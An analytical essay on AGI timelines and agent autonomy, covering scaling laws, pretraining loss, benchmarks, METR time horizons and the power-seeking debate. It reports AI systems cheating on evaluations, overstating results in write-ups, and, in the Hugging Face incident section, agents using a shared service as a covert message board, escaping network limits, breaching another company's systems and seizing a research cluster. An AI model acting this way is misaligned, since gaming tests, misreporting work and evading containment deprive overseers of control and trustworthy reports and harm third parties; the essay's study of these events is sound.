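| Karpathy | About a decade | Interview with Patel, October 2025 |
| Sutskever | 5 to 20 years | Interview with Patel, November 2025 |
| Ng | Decades away or longer | The Batch, November 2025 |
| Li | No known forecast | |

If "soon" means by 2028, only Suleyman gives a firm yes, while Amodei thinks it quite possible and Legg gives even odds. If it means by 2036, Karpathy's estimate of a decade and the early part of Sutskever's range also qualify, and Ng is the only one of the nine who clearly says no.

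The remaining, narrower dispute is whether reinforcement learning on a wide range of tasks will produce models that can handle unfamiliar work whose results are hard to check, and whether that will take two years or twenty.

### What scaling laws predict

Jared Kaplan, Amodei and colleagues published the best-known scaling laws in 2020. Their plots, which the programming podcast CoRecursive reproduces, show a model's loss falling as a power of computing power, data and parameters. A common form of the law for computing power is

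*L*(*C*) = *L*₀ + *a* × *C*^(−*b*)

where *L* is the loss and *C* is the computing power used in training. *L*₀ is a floor that no model can get below, because some of what people write is unpredictable. Researchers find *a* and *b* by training small models and fitting a curve to the results.

If *b* is 0.05, close to the value in the 2020 paper, using 100 times as much computing power multiplies the second term by 100^(−0.05), or about 0.79. This removes about 21% of the part of the loss that training can reduce. If the floor were 0.50 and the model started at a loss of 0.90, the reducible part would fall from 0.40 to about 0.32, and the total loss to about 0.82. Halving the reducible part would take 2²⁰, or roughly a million, times as much computing power.

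These are poor returns for the money, which is why Sutskever could say that another hundredfold increase would make a difference without transforming everything. But the formula can't settle whether he is right, because it describes the average quality of a model's predictions, not its abilities. Suppose a passage of 1,000 word fragments contains one that gives the answer to a hard problem. A model that raises its probability for that fragment from 1% to 90% goes from almost never giving the answer to usually giving it, yet its average loss on the passage falls by only 0.0045, a drop another model could match just by getting better at punctuation.

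Researchers can work out afterwards which abilities appeared at which loss, but they have a poor record of predicting this. When OpenAI published its own losses in November 2026, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk for more than twenty years, said that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

### OpenAI's loss record

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that most AI techniques only harness intelligence that comes from training a good predictor. He proposed that companies track pretraining loss, and he released OpenAI's figures although they would help competitors. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model, at about 0.76, began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects more transformative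 abilities at losses between 0.70 and 0.68.

A loss of 0.91 means that the model gave the correct next fragment of text a probability of about 40%, on a geometric average, and a loss of 0.76 means about 47%. Pachocki's window is around 50%, the same as the chance of guessing a coin toss correctly.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, fitted two straight lines to the losses of the 13 models on OpenAI's chart, all tested on the same unseen sample of OpenAI's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend put the speedup at four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). A model with a loss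 of 0.76 would be about three years from the middle of Pachocki's window at the old rate, and between five and six months from it at the new rate.

Much therefore depends on whether the break is real and will last. Mowshowitz collected the doubts in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase. OpenAI's test sample is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. OpenAI also changed how it cuts text into fragments between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer fragments are harder to predict, so a model can look worse after such a change even if it isn't. If OpenAI did not correct for this, some of the apparent flatness before 2026 is not real. Mowshowitz himself thinks the acceleration is probably genuine.

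If it is, the next question is what caused it. Under the formula above, each further multiplication of computing power lowers the loss by less, so a fall seven times as steep requires either a huge increase in computing power or better methods. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Sebastian Raschka (2026), who writes textbooks on language models, welcomed the chart as proof that pretraining has not reached a plateau, but wished for the same plot against computing power instead of dates. Without that plot, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the fall came from scaling and how much from new ideas, which is what Amodei and Sutskever disagree about.

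gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, offers an unexciting explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. Then, around March 2026, it finished a model code-named Spud, which Greg Brockman described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account OpenAI fixed its problems, applied the ordinary improvements it had been saving up and used computers that had been waiting for a good enough recipe. The catch-up would then end when the backlog did.

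Anthropic's figures, released on 4 December, give this explanation some support. Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026 but with a less obvious break, partly because it had kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two companies use different test data, so only the shapes of their loss curves are comparable, not the levels. Catching up probably explains much of OpenAI's break, but it does not explain why Anthropic's loss also began to fall faster.

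Sutskever's record on this is mixed. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so Sutskever was describing a real problem in November 2025. Events in the following months suggest that it was more a problem at OpenAI than a limit of pretraining.

### Progress that the loss does not measure

OpenAI's models improved a great deal while their loss did not change. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 scored 126 on it in March 2023, and GPT-5.2 scored 153 in December 2025.

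Most of that gain came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, makes this his main reply to Pachocki. Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and now its chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool, but it does not depend on the second stage of training at all. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the clearest example. GPT-4o and o3, an early reasoning model, had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149. (Epoch's own table has them slightly closer, at about 129 and 147.)

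Pachocki wants companies to agree on levels of loss that none will pass until it can better understand and monitor its models. A company at the limit could continue with reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, or use the wait to find better training methods. Kaplan therefore wants other measures alongside loss. Lorica would add the share of AI development done by AI.

Epoch's index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. Claude Fable 5 scored 162 in June 2026, and Epoch's newsletter of 11 November reported a score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. At 14 points a year, the score would have been about 168 by then, so the newer model was roughly five months ahead of the trend. Epoch's margins of error on recent models are about three points either way, and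 one model is weak evidence of a new trend.

Neither the index nor a similar one that METR keeps shows a break in early 2026 to match the break in OpenAI's loss. In a research note of 5 December, METR hypothesized that models also differ in how well they use a long run of output, and that progress in this can raise benchmark scores when the loss barely changes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that the abilities most useful for AI research are becoming harder to measure.

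This evidence supports Amodei's broad version of the scaling hypothesis over the narrow one. When pretraining stalled, progress continued through reinforcement learning, and pretraining later recovered. But the evidence doesn't show when AGI will arrive. The index's scale is set by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and no score on it marks human level, so a steady gain of 14 points a year doesn't tell us how far away AGI is.

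### The mathematics of autumn 2026

Mathematics provides better evidence than any index, because a famous open problem is a test that nobody could have trained on.

On 5 October, Alman and Vassilevska Williams published *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026), which refuted two standard assumptions about how quickly a computer can solve certain basic problems. An internal Anthropic model had found the proof, and the two computer scientists simplified and strengthened it. The exponents fall only slightly, one from 2 to 1.9992 and the other from 3 to 2.9995, but the assumptions had ruled out any such gain, and other researchers had built a large body of theory on them.

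Three weeks later OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This result is half of a Millennium Prize problem. A committee of outside experts accepted the proof in November, though Douglas, Gross and colleagues complained in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026) that the proof did not properly credit the human work behind it. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed the same month. On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settled the invariant subspace problem with a counterexample.

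These results are strong evidence against one reading of Sutskever's comparison between models and a student who has over-practised for contests, because the models have done original work that the best people in the field had failed to do for decades. Pachocki also links the first groundbreaking results to a particular level of loss, which suggests that better pretraining contributed alongside reinforcement learning.

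They are less informative about general intelligence. Computers can check proofs, and people had already chosen the famous problems, so the results don't settle Hassabis's doubts about work that is hard to check and about finding good questions. Amodei told Patel that he was very confident about tasks with checkable results, and the autumn's proofs confirm that part of his forecast. His remaining doubt, about 5%, concerned work such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing tool CRISPR or writing a novel. He was almost sure that AI would learn to do such work too, because he already saw ability spreading from checkable tasks to the others.

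### How well AI does AI research

AI research is a better test because it mixes work that a computer can check with work that needs judgement. It also matters more than any other subject to when AGI arrives, because AI systems that can do AI research can look for Sutskever's missing idea themselves.

In October 2026, METR studied from inside Anthropic how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that abilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that most of the acceleration probably came from AI doing research. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a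 majority of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders have to take much of this on trust.

The best public objection comes from the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong page begun in 2024. OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. Nobody attributed that to AI doing research, because agents were not good enough then. Anthropic's models did not speed up in 2024 but did so very similarly in late 2025, so Anthropic may just have adopted the same technique later. Epoch AI found it hard to separate the causes of even the 2024 acceleration, because companies began using more reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and more computing power per answer within a few months. The objection is strong against the public scores, but METR also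 saw private evidence, and outsiders can't judge how well that evidence answers the objection.

AI models have done much worse when tested directly on research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human-invented one that they had never seen. The models could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weak evidence of an ability to invent one.

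Kirgis and colleagues used a different design in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), giving agents two research questions from unpublished work so that the agents could not look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. Two projects is a very small sample, and experts may be especially critical of work on their own subject. Still, as Hassabis would have expected, the agents failed at deciding what was worth finding out and judging whether they had found it.

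METR's doubling and these failures can both be real. Suppose a researcher spends half their time on engineering that agents can do almost instantly, and the other half choosing questions and judging results. With agents doing the engineering, research goes 1 / (1 − 0.5) = 2 times as fast, and it stays at that speed however good the agents get at engineering. Going ten times as fast would require automating 90% of the work, including much of the judgement. Real research is messier, since experiments take time to run and faster engineering lets people try more of them. But the arithmetic shows why a large speed-up now is only moderate evidence that a runaway process will follow.

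These tests used models from the summer, but the autumn's mathematical results came from newer ones. Repeating Epoch's experiment on the latest models, with a new method that could not have been in their training data, would be more informative than further argument.

### Easy questions and narrow training

Sutskever complained that models fail in ways no capable person would. Google researchers tested something close to this in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026), a set of 544 questions that people find easy. They chose questions that at least one model had already got wrong and tested 18 models on them. The best five answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the errors, and extra reasoning helped much less with images than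 with text.

The first number counts against Sutskever's position, and the second supports it fairly well. The best models now nearly pass a test set made of models' known failures, so the old faults are disappearing fast. But a person who can read a clock face can still read it when the picture is turned slightly. A model with an independent 97% chance of being right on each attempt would be right five times in a row only about 86% of the time (0.97⁵). That may be acceptable for a search engine, but not for an employee who does the same task every day.

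Epoch's study of whether progress had sped up found an acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models on three of its four measures. The exception was WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems that allows a model five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools. A single straight line fitted the WeirdML results best, which indicates steady progress with no acceleration. Epoch suggests that companies had not aimed their reinforcement learning at tasks of this kind. If so, the training helped more with the tasks it covered than with others, as Sutskever said it would, though progress on WeirdML did continue.

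### Surveys and the pace of institutions

Specialists surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute in April and May 2026 expect a much longer wait than most of the nine. The institute asked when AI would beat the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Among those assuming that this happens this century, the median expert answered 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good forecasting record) answered 2047, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026).

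These dates are not directly comparable with Amodei's. A single occupation that is hard to automate is enough to delay the panel's milestone, whereas Amodei's requires only "most" fields. The panel also answered before the autumn's proofs and before OpenAI's loss record was public, and a median does not show how much its members disagree. Even so, the difference in wording cannot fully explain a gap of about twenty years.

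Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan doubt that the date of a technical threshold matters as much as people think. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they accept that AI is transformative and that its abilities will keep improving quickly. But they argue that the speed of AI's effects will depend on how quickly people and organizations change. They take the automation of AI research seriously but don't assume that it will end in superintelligence, partly because they see a "growing chasm" between models' performance on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones.

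Amodei partly agrees. He told Patel that models' capabilities are advancing fast and that their spread through the economy is also fast but comes later, because lawyers, security reviews and old software slow it down. Start-ups adopted Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, months before large companies did. As evidence that adoption is still fast, he cited Anthropic's revenue, which grew from zero to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024 and to $9–10 billion in 2025. That growth is extraordinary for a company, but the revenue is a tiny part of the world economy, and Amodei admitted that it could not keep growing at the same rate.

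Patel replied that people often use slow adoption to excuse what models can't do. An AI system can read a company's whole message history in minutes, its copies can share what they learn, and an employer can add more copies of one it already trusts. Yet employers still pay people more than $50 trillion a year, despite the trouble of recruiting them. Patel argued that if AI could replace those people, companies would find it easier to take on than a new employee. This is a good argument against blaming slow adoption entirely on institutions, and it gives Sutskever and Ng some support. It is weaker for hospitals, courts and government offices, where the law often requires a person to do the job.

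### Predictions and what would change them

Amodei has made the most predictions with dates. In 2025 he said that AI would write 90% of the lines of code within three to six months, and in February 2026 he said this had happened at Anthropic and some other places. Patel pointed out that compilers already write all machine code, so lines are a poor measure of productivity, and Amodei agreed that the test was weak. At Davos he made a stronger forecast, that models might handle all of software engineering by sometime between July 2026 and January 2027. In September OpenAI's agents still often needed a person's help with longer tasks, so the early end of that range was too optimistic.

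Amodei should worry if the gap between models' proofs and their judgement widens. If models keep solving famous problems through 2027 but still cannot invent a good training method or run a research project that experts accept, he would have to increase his 5% doubt about work that can't be checked. He also expects reinforcement learning to generalize more as companies broaden it, but WeirdML provides no evidence for this.

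In November 2025, Sutskever predicted that existing methods would keep improving but that something important would still be missing. The methods have kept improving, and progress in 2026 seems to have exceeded his expectations. His claim that something is missing has not had a fair test. He says models lack an apprentice's ability to learn a new trade in a few weeks, and proving theorems after enormous amounts of training does not demonstrate that ability. An ordinary language model that had it would be evidence against him. If SSI releases a model that has it because of an idea its larger rivals didn't have, he would be right and Amodei's hypothesis would be in serious doubt.

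Pachocki's prediction may be tested before either of theirs. He wrote that there could conceivably be an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, like the one in mathematics. Because he said "conceivably," he won't have been wrong if it doesn't happen. If it does happen and AI systems find the advances, it will matter much less whether current methods are enough, since systems built with those methods will have found the ones that replace them.

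Theorems are unlikely to change Ng's mind, because his argument is about context. The office chores he would not trust to a model in November 2025, such as screening job applications, are a good test. A business could try a new model on them within a few weeks, without custom engineering. If a model did them as well as a good junior employee in many different businesses, Ng would lose most of his reason for saying "decades".

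## Will capable systems become autonomous agents?

People who argue about agents often conflate three claims: that AI will be able to work alone for days or weeks, that people will let it, and that it will acquire goals its makers did not intend. Any one of these can be true without the others. A company might own a system that could run a laboratory and still make it ask permission before every experiment. A system might work alone for a month on exactly what its owner wanted. A chatbot might have unintended goals and do little harm because nobody has given it the means to act.

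Amodei's definition of powerful AI covers ability and assumes some of the choice. He describes a system that works for weeks "in the way a smart employee would, asking for clarification as necessary". Such an employee has no hidden aims, so Amodei's fear of losing control must rest on the third claim.

On ability, the leaders who have made forecasts differ mainly about dates, from Amodei's possible one or two years to Ng's decades, though Ng expects automated workflows much sooner. Legg's forecast concerns ability alone. The other eight have also taken positions that bear on choice and aims:

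| Leader | Will people let it work alone? | Will it have unintended aims? |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Yes, so the law should stop AI from building its successors unsupervised (November 2026) | Quite possibly, in forms that are hard to predict (January 2026) |
| Hassabis | Wants international minimum standards for deployment (January 2026) | Researchers can solve this with enough time (January 2026) |
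| Schulman | Signed the call for tools to pace automated AI development (July 2026) | Helped write a paper on AI accidents (2016) |
| Sutskever | Leans towards gradual release (November 2025) | Unreliable generalization may make alignment harder (November 2025) |
| Karpathy | Yes, until few people understand the whole (October 2025) | Some systems could go rogue (October 2025) |
| Ng | Yes, with rules for risky applications (December 2023) | Less than 1 in 1,000 for a system bent on wiping out humanity (December 2023) |
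| Li | Prefers rules from each field's own regulator (August 2026) | Chatbots have no intentions (February 2025) |
| Suleyman | They should set firm limits (November 2025) | Nobody can yet guarantee otherwise (November 2025) |

The leaders also differ in how they combine the claims. Ng is happy for businesses to delegate work to agents because he thinks a rogue system is very unlikely. Suleyman takes unintended aims seriously, so he wants people to deny AI much of its independence. Karpathy's worry hardly depends on the third claim, because in his scenario people lose control by delegating more work than they can follow.

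### Reliability over many steps

In his October 2025 interview with Patel, Karpathy described progress on self-driving cars as a "march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, one that works 99% of the time has two, and each further nine takes about as much work as the one before. One nine is enough for an impressive demonstration, but a car carrying passengers around a city or an unsupervised agent needs many more.

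If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and a single mistake ruins the job, it completes *n* steps with probability *p*ⁿ.

| Reliability per step | Chance of completing 100 steps | Length of task it completes half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | About 1 in 38,000 | About 7 steps |
| 99% | About 37% | About 69 steps |
| 99.9% | About 90% | About 693 steps |

Each extra nine of reliability lets an agent complete tasks about ten times longer. If a team added nines at a steady rate, the length of its agents' tasks would grow exponentially, so someone can believe both that nines come slowly, as Karpathy does, and that progress is rapid.

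This arithmetic assumes that the agent never repairs a mistake. Suppose instead that it gets one step in a hundred wrong but catches and fixes nine out of ten of those errors. Only one step in a thousand then does lasting damage, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to about 90%, the same as if the agent's reliability per step had risen from 99% to 99.9%. Recovery works well when the agent can see its mistake and undo it, as a programmer can after a failed test, which is probably one reason agents became useful in programming first. An agent that has emailed the wrong customer or deleted the only copy of a file can't recover this way.

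The arithmetic also wrongly treats every step as equally risky. METR ran GPT-5, released in August 2025, several times on each of a set of tasks that take a human expert 90 minutes to three hours. The model succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If errors were just bad luck, it would have had mixed results on nearly all of them. Many failures evidently come from something the model can't do at all, so more attempts won't fix them.

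### The length of tasks that agents complete

METR has also produced the best-known measurements of the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its researchers pay skilled people to do each task and record how long successful attempts take. They then run an agent on each task six times and fit a curve relating its chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the fitted chance of success is 50%. It measures the difficulty of tasks, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the agent works alone for two hours. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

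GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Claude Opus 4.6, released only two and a half months later. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January 2026 that the record would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. By March she thought this much too conservative. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November, after METR had added much longer tasks, the best models could complete work that takes a person about a week (roughly 40 working hours, the upper end of Cotra's range), and the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months.

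At that pace, a tenfold increase takes almost exactly a year. If failures were independent, agents would be gaining one nine of reliability a year, and Karpathy's forecast of a decade would look slow unless a trustworthy digital employee needs many nines. But the 50% horizon is a low standard for an employee. On the same assumption, an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of about 35 minutes. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more short tasks and a single faulty task could distort the result. METR expects a similar trend at higher reliability.

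The measurements have become much less precise as the models have improved. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May 2026 METR was warning on its website that figures above 16 hours were unreliable, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that only five of METR's 228 tasks took people that long. The newer set has longer tasks, but METR mostly estimated how long a person would need for them.

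Cheating also made time horizons hard to measure. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model cheated on so many tasks that its horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those runs, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these a sound measurement. The 11-hour figure is the most useful for an employer, who wants the job done. The 270-hour figure is more relevant to safety, because an agent that cheats successfully has still found a way to do something difficult.

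### Benchmarks and real work

METR's original tasks come with clear instructions and a result that a computer can check. They resemble work that a new contractor could do with little background, and METR warns that agents do worse on messier work, so the update that Kinniment and colleagues published in November included some tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers to use. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the researchers considered none of the tests useful, and models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Faisal reports that METR nonetheless rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from a year earlier, when it had rated every model clearly below.

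OpenAI's internal figures show the same unevenness. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents, working without help, completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They did well at monitoring training runs but failed 75% of complex programming tasks for inference software, which runs a finished model.

The writer and investor Ramez Naam thinks figures like these discredit the popular charts. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares the horizons that a benchmark trend implies with data from OpenAI and Google, using an 80% success rate. According to Faisal's account of the analysis, the horizon on real work was only about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. The benchmark trend implied horizons 33 and 41 times as long.

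Those multiples are less damaging than they look. Naam derived the benchmark figures from Epoch's capabilities index, not from METR's tests of the same models, and some of the jobs that staff give to agents may be impossible, which would sharply lower an 80% horizon. Even a constant 33-fold gap would amount to only five doublings, or about 18 months at the pace METR recently measured. Naam's more serious finding is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's horizon on real work lengthened much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. If that continues, nobody can extend METR's curve to predict when agents will replace employees.

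The Remote Labor Index is better evidence for the optimists because it uses work that people pay for. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025. They gave agents paid freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of the projects. Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* in November 2026, compared with about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

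A sixteenfold rise in 13 months is hard to reconcile with the idea that agents improve only on artificial tests, but their work would still leave a client dissatisfied with nearly six projects in ten. Freelance projects also start with a brief and end with a delivery, whereas Karpathy's standard was an intern who remembers what colleagues said last week. The index suggests that his estimate of a decade was too long for self-contained jobs, but it is much weaker evidence about jobs that depend on learning a workplace.

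### Suleyman's case for limits

Mustafa Suleyman thinks people should decide how autonomous AI becomes before its capabilities determine the outcome. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), he announced a Microsoft team, which he initially led, to build extremely capable AI that would always serve people. He wanted the team's systems to focus on particular problems, with "real restrictions on autonomy", and contrasted them with an unbounded system that keeps improving itself.

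Suleyman distinguished between containing a system, which means securing and controlling it, and aligning it, which he described as making it care enough about people not to harm them. He argued that if a system keeps getting smarter, its makers have to keep doing both forever. Every other company, start-up and government with such a system has to do the same, and criminals won't try. He wrote that he had met nobody with a reassuring answer to this, and concluded that developers should build systems for which the problem is smaller.

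Medicine is Suleyman's main example. Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, solved 85% of a set of very difficult published cases, while doctors solved about 20% at best. It also ordered fewer expensive tests. An excellent diagnostic system does not need to run a company or redesign itself, so Suleyman expects people to get most of AI's benefits from a series of such specialized systems. In *Toward Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), a version of this argument for Project Syndicate, he wrote that AI "must forever remain unequivocally subordinate to humanity".

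Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, reports that Microsoft would put human control ahead of maximum capability. Suleyman accepts this trade-off and, in the same article, calls acceleration at all costs "a crazy suicide mission".

The proposal is sensible for diagnosis, where a doctor can read the system's answer before anyone acts on it. But a system with a narrow purpose can still act autonomously, as an agent that only buys groceries does when it spends money without asking. Even Suleyman's best example of a specialist system, MAI-DxO, works by coordinating general-purpose language models. His essay also promises everyone an AI companion that will "get things done". In a Bloomberg interview, he said that autonomous assistants could become reliably useful within six to 18 months and predicted that agents could handle the next year's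 holiday shopping, according to Particle.news' *Mustafa Suleyman Sets ‘Humanist Superintelligence’ Red Lines*. He evidently wants limits on autonomy that would still allow shopping agents, but he has not said exactly what those limits are.

### The commercial pull towards agents

Suleyman writes that the largest obstacle to his plan is the same prisoner's dilemma that makes a slowdown difficult. Less safe systems may develop faster and operate more freely, so he thinks companies and governments will have to coordinate.

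Companies face strong pressure to let agents work unchecked. Suppose an agent finishes a two-hour job in 20 minutes and a person needs 10 minutes to check the result. One person can then keep two agents busy. If the person checks only one job in ten, they can supervise twenty agents, and if nobody checks anything, the only limit is the cost of computing. As agents improve, managers find fewer mistakes and checking becomes harder to justify. A company can therefore end up with highly autonomous agents without anyone having decided that it should.

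AI companies sell delegation as a benefit. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it told customers that they could "delegate tasks with greater confidence in Astra's judgment". OpenAI also uses agents in its own research. Its *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated research intern, a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Udinmwen's article puts the cost of coding agents at up to $23,000 a day for the heaviest users among AI researchers. Spending on that scale gives a company good reason to keep its agents working outside staff hours.

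People at OpenAI still decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. OpenAI described the automated researcher as working "under human supervision", and wrote that having reasons to build one did not make rapid self-improvement a good idea. But its stated plan is to hand over more of the work between those decisions. The gradual loss of control that Karpathy describes could happen there if people continue to approve research that they no longer follow in detail.

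### The dispute over power-seeking

Amodei takes a middle position on whether AI will acquire aims that nobody gave it. In his January 2026 essay, he rejects the argument that a model trained on many tasks will learn to seek power in general, because power helps with most of them, and will eventually take power from people. He objects that this argument relies on several hidden assumptions, above all that a model pursues one narrow goal with perfect consistency. Anthropic's researchers have found models to be psychologically messier than that. Models pick up humanlike personalities from the text they learn to predict, and later training selects and adjusts those personalities.

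Amodei does not find this messiness reassuring. Models are trained on many stories in which AI rebels, and might come to expect the same of themselves. A model might take a moral idea to an extreme, for example by deciding that humanity deserves to die for its treatment of animals. It might seek power because it has a domineering personality, without calculating that power would be useful. Amodei does not think any particular one of these is likely, but he thinks training is unpredictable enough for something of the kind to happen, and that it would be catastrophic in a highly capable, autonomous system.

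Defenders of the older argument can reply that he has described a different one. Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) and Nick Bostrom's later work start from an agent's goals, not from habits a model picks up in training. A capable agent can work out that staying switched on and having more resources would help it reach its goals, even if its training never rewarded power, just as Hinton's traveller can work out the need to get to an airport first. The argument does not require a single goal either, because an agent with ten aims can use money and computing power for all ten. Omohundro wrote that these drives would be present "unless explicitly counteracted", so he did not consider them inevitable.

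That reply is right about Omohundro, but Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares did express the certainty Amodei objects to in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The older argument also has a gap. It applies to an agent only to the extent that the agent plans consistently towards some outcome, and a model whose behaviour changes with the wording of a request may not do that for long. However, developers are trying to make agents more consistent because customers want agents that stay on task. If they succeed, Amodei's objection will be weaker.

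If Amodei is right, faults should vary from one model to the next, depending on the details of training. But if the older argument is right, agents with quite different tasks should increasingly seek the same few things, such as access and resources, as they get better at planning.

### The Hugging Face incident

In mid-July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous agent system had broken into its computers. It reported that the system had carried out tens of thousands of actions over a weekend, and its staff later reconstructed more than 17,000 of them, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Hugging Face did not know which model was responsible. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible.

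OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how AI agents got round two restrictions during a cybersecurity test. The agents had to exploit flaws in software to retrieve a hidden answer, and OpenAI ran them with reduced safeguards to find the limit of their abilities. It had not given them open internet access, and it meant agents with separate tasks to work separately. But the agents used a shared internal service as a message board, found a way onto the internet, and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for solutions to the test. An unreleased research model did most of this, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which had cheated in METR's tests, also took part.

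The agents obtained limited private data from Hugging Face and, later, full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. They did not affect OpenAI's customers. Hugging Face's security team stopped the activity on its own systems. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, eight days after the main intrusion began. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams had seen agents using a message board, but the people who dealt with the resulting problems in early July did not realise what it meant.

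The incident is impressive evidence of ability. Agents kept a difficult operation going for days, divided the work among themselves and built on one another's discoveries, all without human direction. But it took many agents, which reverses Karpathy's arithmetic. If each of 300 independent attempts has a 1% chance of finding a way in, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. A group of intruders needs only one success, which it can then share, while an employee has to be right nearly every time. The agents could also see immediately whether an attack had worked. So the incident does not show that one agent could do a person's job for a week, or that agents have the judgement that METR found lacking.

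The incident complicates Suleyman's argument about choice. OpenAI had chosen to limit these agents, and they worked around the limits. A restriction on autonomy is useful only if the system can't get around it, so the containment problem he hoped to reduce remains. The agents' task was also narrow, and they went outside its boundaries to finish it. Suleyman could fairly answer that a diagnostic system with no hacking skill would have stayed where it was, and that OpenAI had deliberately weakened the safeguards. The incident is therefore weak evidence of how the same models behave in ordinary products with their protections on. It does show that a company can choose caution after a scare, since OpenAI imposed strict controls that slowed its research and delayed some of its training.

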